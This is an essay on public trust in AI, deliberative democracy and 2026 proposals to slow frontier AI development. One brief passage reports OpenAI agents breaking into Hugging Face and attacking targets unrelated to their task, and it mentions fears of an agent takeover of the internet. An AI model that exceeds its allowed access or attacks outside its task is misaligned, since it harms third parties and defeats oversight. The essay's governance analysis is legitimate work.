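Experiments that tell people about a law or a citizens' assembly would more directly test whether such measures raise trust, but research on attitudes to AI relies much more on ordinary surveys. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. They report that knowing about AI policies or public deliberations appears to influence whether people see a use of AI as legitimate. But people may not trust a use of AI they see as legitimate, since someone can accept that a bank has the right to use a loan model and still expect the model to treat her badly.

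Researchers could adapt the design of *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), in which people read descriptions of AI used for taxes, welfare or bail. Some descriptions mentioned only the AI's benefits, while others added a problem, such as the difficulty of contesting its decisions. In a version about lending, some people could read that their bank had signed ethical principles, others that a regulator had recently fined a bank, and others that a citizens' assembly had written the rules. If some people in each group also saw a good test result for the lending model and the rest saw a bad one, researchers could learn whether the information led people to trust the models that tested well or to trust all models more.

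The evidence is better on whether a participatory process helps people accept a decision they dislike, which political scientists call "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. The researchers tested two tools. The first was a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI system asked people about their lives and opinions. The second was a chart that placed interviewees by how much an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could open an interviewee's profile and listen to recordings of that person's experiences. The researchers randomly gave each person both tools, one or neither. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

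Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and understood it better (by 0.77), both large effects. The display also seemed to make people more willing to abide by the result (by 0.34), but that estimate is less certain (p = 0.06). It had no clear effect on support for the policy.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only an estimated 0.18 standard deviations or so (0.71 minus 0.53) for people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. A government that asks the public for its views on AI and then decides against them may get the same reaction.

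The votes had no real consequences, the proposals were not about AI, and 181 people are few for an experiment with four groups. A more important problem for warranted trust is that the display raised trust in a process that did not deserve it. To make sure everyone lost, the researchers decided the results in advance and selected which profiles each person saw, so that most people appeared to be on the other side. One participant who did not see the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". Some who did see it doubted the percentages until hearing their own recordings persuaded them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had not selected them fairly. A dishonest government could use a similar display to gain trust it does not deserve.

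### Why the level of trust is the wrong measure

More trust can be a bad result. Suppose that 70 out of 100 AI systems deserve trust and 30 do not. If people cannot tell them apart and use half of each kind, they use 35 trustworthy systems and 15 untrustworthy ones.

An advertising campaign persuades people to use 80% of the good AI systems and 80% of the bad ones. An audit helps people tell them apart, so they use 80% of the good systems and 20% of the bad ones.

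| | Good systems in use | Bad systems in use | Total in use | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| After the campaign | 56 | 24 | 80 | 62 |
| After the audit | 56 | 6 | 62 | 80 |

A choice is correct if people use a good system or avoid a bad one. The campaign and the audit each add 21 uses of good systems, but the campaign also adds nine uses of bad systems, while the audit removes nine. A pollster who measured only how much people used AI would prefer the campaign, by 80 uses to 62, even though the audit leads to 18 more correct choices.

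The campaign could still be better than doing nothing, since 21 benefits outweigh nine harms if a bad system does as much harm as a good one does good. But if each bad system does more than about 2.3 times that much harm (21 divided by nine), the campaign leaves people worse off. An unreliable program that recommends films might stay below that threshold, while one that chooses cancer treatments probably would not.

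The example uses adoption as a stand-in for trust, but the two often differ. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of people regularly used AI but only 46% were willing to trust it. The audit also works only if people notice and understand its results, and the investment experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. The kind of authority Knowles and Richards want could avoid that problem by taking bad systems off the market. A law could therefore greatly improve people's choices without changing their survey answers at all.

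### Has trust become a commodity?

In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) argue that much writing about AI treats trust as a commodity. Companies and governments need people to use AI systems and supply them with data, so they ask how to get more public trust and neglect the question of whether the systems deserve it.

Krüger and Wilson reached this view after reading more than 100 publications, including 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. The Nordic Council of Ministers, for example, described trust as "a type of gold for the Nordic countries". Denmark's AI strategy presented its citizens' trust as a good basis for introducing AI. Others called trust a "lubricant", or warned that people who rejected AI would be left behind. Krüger and Wilson acknowledge that their sample was selective, so it cannot show how common such language is. Biały and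 colleagues provide some support for the idea that trust dominates the subject. In the studies they reviewed, the word appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of those studies were specifically about trust.

Krüger and Wilson also object to the words "undertrust" and "overtrust", because they imply that trust is a quantity that can be measured. The objection also applies to the example of the 100 systems, because someone has to decide which 70 deserve trust, and from whom. A loan model might deserve the trust of a bank that wants to avoid losses, but not that of the applicants it wrongly refuses. If the bank commissions the audit, that model may be counted among the 70.

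Defenders of efforts to build trust reply that distrust also does harm. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes distrust as a barrier to useful technology. It reports that doctors and patients had been slow to adopt medical imaging AI that could have helped them, partly because they did not trust it. In the example of the 100 systems, a scandal that cut the use of both kinds to 20% would spare people nine bad systems but deprive them of 21 good ones. A patient is harmed if her tumour goes unnoticed because her hospital refused a reliable program, even if no one traces the harm to distrust.

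This is a good reason to help people recognise reliable systems, but not to raise trust in AI generally. Afroogh and colleagues also list regulatory, legal and ethical concerns among the obstacles to AI in medical imaging, and some of the doctors who held back may have been right to wait for better evidence. Krüger and Wilson welcome trust-building efforts that respond to public concerns. Both sides could support an audit whose criteria the affected people helped choose.

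Trust in AI fell between 2022 and 2024. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report suggests that people relied on AI less because they had used it more and noticed its mistakes. If so, they may have become better at judging it. A government that mainly wants people to adopt AI would try to reverse the fall, but one that wants warranted trust would first find out which systems people had stopped relying on and whether those systems worked.

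## Whether deliberation can keep pace with AI development

Audits, laws and citizens' assemblies take time, and AI systems keep changing in the meantime. Supporters of deliberation can try to slow AI development or deliberate faster.

### How long agreement takes

Three earlier cases give a rough idea of how long a society needs to agree on something and act on it:

| Process | Began | Ended | Time |
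|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's assembly and referendum on abortion | October 2016 | May 2018 | 1 year 7 months |
| UNESCO's *Recommendation* on AI | March 2020 | November 2021 | 1 year 8 months |
| EU AI Act, from the Commission's proposal to the rules on lending | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |

Deliberation itself took up little of this time. UNESCO's experts wrote their first version in six weeks, a deliberative poll lasts a weekend, and even a long assembly meets for only a few months. Most of the time goes to recruiting people, consulting, negotiating and waiting for a government to act.

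In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He points out that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the largest AI developers.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median date of July 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the group's model and got February 2029. The dates differ mainly because ronbodkin assumes a different rate at which AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement is useful in practice. With the group's assumption, the adapted model gives June 2027.

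If a process as long as UNESCO's began in December 2026, it would end in August 2028, about a year after the earlier forecast and six months before the later one. A law that took as long as the EU's would arrive in 2033. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 and advises campaigners to drop plans that won't produce results within six to 12 months, which would rule out all three processes in the table.

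But some questions can wait longer than others. Societies will still need to decide in 2029 whether a bank may refuse a loan without human review. A company may have to decide every few months whether to let its newest model help build the next one, and no assembly could meet each time. An assembly could set limits in advance, as Xiyue suggests for emergencies, if it met early enough.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

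In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, because they attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with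 similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on making AI safer. He added that slowing down would allow time for "the necessary public deliberations", but most of his argument concerned technical work.

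Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He publicly agreed with Amodei the same day and promised evaluators the same access, in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Two days later he wrote that companies need not wait for Congress or for the antitrust exemption Amodei had requested so that rivals could legally coordinate. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run it expects to make its models much more capable, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

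Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown that held every company to the same speed would protect the leader's position. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leader choose the speed, even if the proposal is right.

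### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislators to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

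The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures, from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
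| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. The longer waits also have limited effects, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The paper used the AI Futures Project's own model, so its results are not independent support for that model.

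Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, while the rest of the world gains a few days. The delay may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used it for its stated purpose of securing the model.

The waits Amodei proposes, however, would allow almost no time for public deliberation. Two or three days would be long enough for the weekend of a deliberative poll, but not for recruiting the participants. Four months might be enough for a citizens' assembly that already had its members and funding. Even the longest wait he proposes is well short of the year or two he hoped to gain, and far shorter than the centuries Ord imagined for the long reflection.

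Several critics want a halt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than drive a little slower. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks safety will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

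Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause would sacrifice AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The second objection depends on what rivals would do, and an agreement that both sides could verify might remove it.

### Racing as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think such an agreement is possible because AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, are in a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. The stag represents a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead someone gains by racing.

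Some invented numbers show how the argument works. They give the value of each outcome to one company, which has one rival:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. The company can expect 4p if it slows down, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Slowing down is better when 4p > 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow down will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. If a trusted witness raised that estimate to 70%, the company would slow down without anyone forcing it.

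Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. Racing then gives 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p, so the company races even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness cannot solve it by reassuring the companies.

Even in a stag hunt, more rivals make cooperation harder. If a company has four rivals and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing, the chance that all four slow down must exceed 2/3 for slowing down to be the company's better choice. If the rivals decide independently, each must be more than about 90% likely to slow down. Quick detection lowers the threshold. If a company that found itself slowing down alone could resume racing soon enough to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0, then with one rival it would need only a 50% chance of cooperation.

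### Which game the companies and governments are playing

Landemore and Tang assert that the decision to slow AI development is a stag hunt, but they don't measure what the companies or governments stand to gain. Fear of falling behind is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in each. To tell which game it is, we would need to know whether a company would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too.

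Altman's offer to slow down alongside others and the employees' statement both suggest that OpenAI would slow down if others did. But a company benefits when its rival slows down, whatever it does itself, so it has a reason to promise cooperation even if it intends to race. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because they might report a broken promise. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The evidence therefore favours a stag hunt among the leading American companies, but only slightly, because none of them has yet given up a large advantage under an agreement with the others.

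The evidence about governments is weaker and less encouraging. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the United States has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. But the United States opposed the UN's dialogue on AI, and Amodei himself wants to keep restricting exports to China while the two countries negotiate. A government that will slow down only if it can stay ahead may value its lead more than a shared slowdown, so a prisoner's dilemma is at least as likely between governments as a stag hunt.

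In that case penalties could help where reassurance could not. If racing alone is worth 5 but brings a penalty of 2, such as a fine or a loss of chips, its value falls to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. An American law could impose such penalties on American companies, but no one can impose them on the American and Chinese governments, except perhaps those governments on each other.

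### Could a global assembly be the witness?

Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to be the witness because it would be independent of the companies and of both governments. Its members could not examine a training run, so they would have to rely on technical inspectors. The assembly could choose those inspectors, question them in public and decide what counts as a breach.

A rival government may care more about whether the inspectors are competent and have full access than about whether the assembly represents humanity. The United States and the Soviet Union verified arms treaties by inspecting each other's sites, without any assembly. Chinese members might also be unable to contradict their government safely, which would weaken American confidence in the assembly's reports. The stronger argument for an assembly is that someone has to decide how much AI development must slow, and the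 companies and both governments have a stake in that decision.

A permanent global assembly would take time to set up. In early 2024 Landemore described plans to launch one at a UN summit that September. In March 2025 Patel and Wilson wrote that organisers were setting one up, with an initial focus on climate. Landemore and Tang were still making the case for one on AI in September 2026.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation might usefully slow AI development just enough for people to reach a legitimate decision. This would happen only if companies had to wait for that decision, since otherwise development would continue while the assembly deliberated and its decision would come late.

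### Landemore's three tiers

If there were a few years to spare, Landemore would prefer assemblies that meet in person in as many countries as possible. Because there may not be, Landemore proposed a plan in August 2026 that starts with the fastest method and replaces its results as slower ones finish:

- Consultation by AI: chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into an interim draft within months.
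- Online deliberation: people discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Assemblies: citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then confirms, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The plan relies on the AI companies because no government can reach as many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta reported similar numbers for their assistants. Landemore wants the interim draft to show where regions disagree. For example, people in Western countries might care most about individual privacy, while people in Africa and India might put more weight on development and control of their own data.

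The world would at least have a draft if powerful AI arrives early, and the assemblies could improve it if there is more time. This is the plan's main advantage over the slower processes, which produce nothing usable until they end.

Landemore admits that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected the exclusion. Those corrections often took more than a century. If companies and governments use the draft to make irreversible decisions within two years, the people it left out will have no chance to correct it in time. It would be safer to give the draft an expiry date and use it only for decisions that a later assembly could reverse.

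### From AI mediators to AI representatives

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. People gave it their opinions on an issue, and it wrote statements the group might accept, then revised them in response to their criticism. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Each person still had to contribute at every stage, which limited how many discussions anyone could join.

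Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views in discussions with other people's agents, while another AI drafts the policy. This could let someone be represented in dozens of discussions, including ones that require technical training or confidential information. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

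In the first 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people had to write rules for large groups of AI agents. Some of their ideas were interesting, such as protecting an agent that reports another's misconduct. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

The researchers then gave the agents a budget to divide between four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. More money for one meant less for the others, and the results varied much more. Agents easily agree on wording that requires no trade-offs, so an assembly that wants to find real disagreements should ask for budgets or rankings as well as statements.

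Across 5,947 budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets and subtracted half the total from 100. Someone who wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities would score 80 if the group gave each priority 25 percent.

People gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later or were built on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence, while those built on a Mistral model had less. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference, which is a bad sign for a method meant to let better arguments win. Limits on message length and a random speaking order would remove some of these advantages, but stopping people from telling their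 agents to be uncooperative is harder.

### What 746 people thought of their agents

The researchers next recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget. In another, an agent represented the participant in a discussion with other agents. In the third, the participant joined the discussion personally.

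People liked taking part best and the single AI least. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The first figure depends on how they measured satisfaction, as their results (in standard deviations) show:

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Taking part above single AI | Share recovered |
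|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Taking part in the study's discussions meant talking to four AI agents playing other people, and one participant complained that it was difficult to keep up with them. The study therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred it to being represented by an agent.

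Satisfaction is a weak test because a flattering agent could leave people pleased with a budget that didn't reflect their views. Some participants did notice problems, including one who felt that "my agent was steamrolled". The results are still good enough to justify trying agents on subjects where the public would otherwise have no input.

### Do the models add their own values?

An AI that summarises millions of opinions can distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

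Summaries can also leave out minority concerns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 describe harm to one immigrant neighbourhood. A model might group these under "community impact", and people who read only the summary would not learn about the harm to that neighbourhood.

Landemore suggests using several models to challenge one another's outputs, which would leave a record of the positions considered and dropped. This helps when the models have different biases, but not when they share the same bias. Weinberg's remedies are easier to check. Participants would see how the AI had classified their comments and could report mistakes. Independent testers would compare AI summaries with human ones, and organisers would not use a tool that omitted more dissenting views than the human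 summaries did.

### Can the companies run a deliberation about themselves?

In Landemore's fastest tier, OpenAI, Google and Meta would ask the public who should govern AI and use their own models to interpret the answers. Each company would have an interest in the result. Weinberg compares private control of such tools to privatising election equipment, and warns that public bodies often lack the staff to inspect the tools they buy.

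Landemore replies that no government is moving fast enough to run the deliberation alone, and that the UN should convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the outcome. But the companies could do a lot of damage before then by choosing the questions. A university or public body could write the questions and keep the raw answers, and rival teams could summarise them with open-source tools. The companies would then provide only access to their users. This would probably add weeks to a process that Landemore expects to take months.

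### Can people hand over the thinking?

The most serious objection is that faster deliberation may not be deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI in public debate but call deliberation "inherently slow", because people need time to understand others and change their minds. They want AI to translate, summarise evidence and help people find common ground, while people do the reasoning. If AI produces agreement without this effort, people miss the civic learning that makes them willing to live with the result. Barry and colleagues likewise include a critique of replacing real participants with simulated citizens.

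Anthis and colleagues found that people who sent an agent changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for people who took part. This partly answers the concern that people represented by an agent would keep the same opinions. But the study had no group that simply answered the same questions twice, so nobody can tell how much of either change came from the arguments. Even the people who took part also heard no other person's reasons.

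Anthis and colleagues want agents to extend human participation rather than replace it. For example, agents could spend a day finding the points on which 10,000 people disagree, and an assembly could then discuss only those points at its weekend meetings. The people represented could read the main arguments and vote on the assembly's proposal. This would save time on collecting and sorting opinions, but the assembly would still need weekends to meet, and a government or company would still have to wait for the vote.
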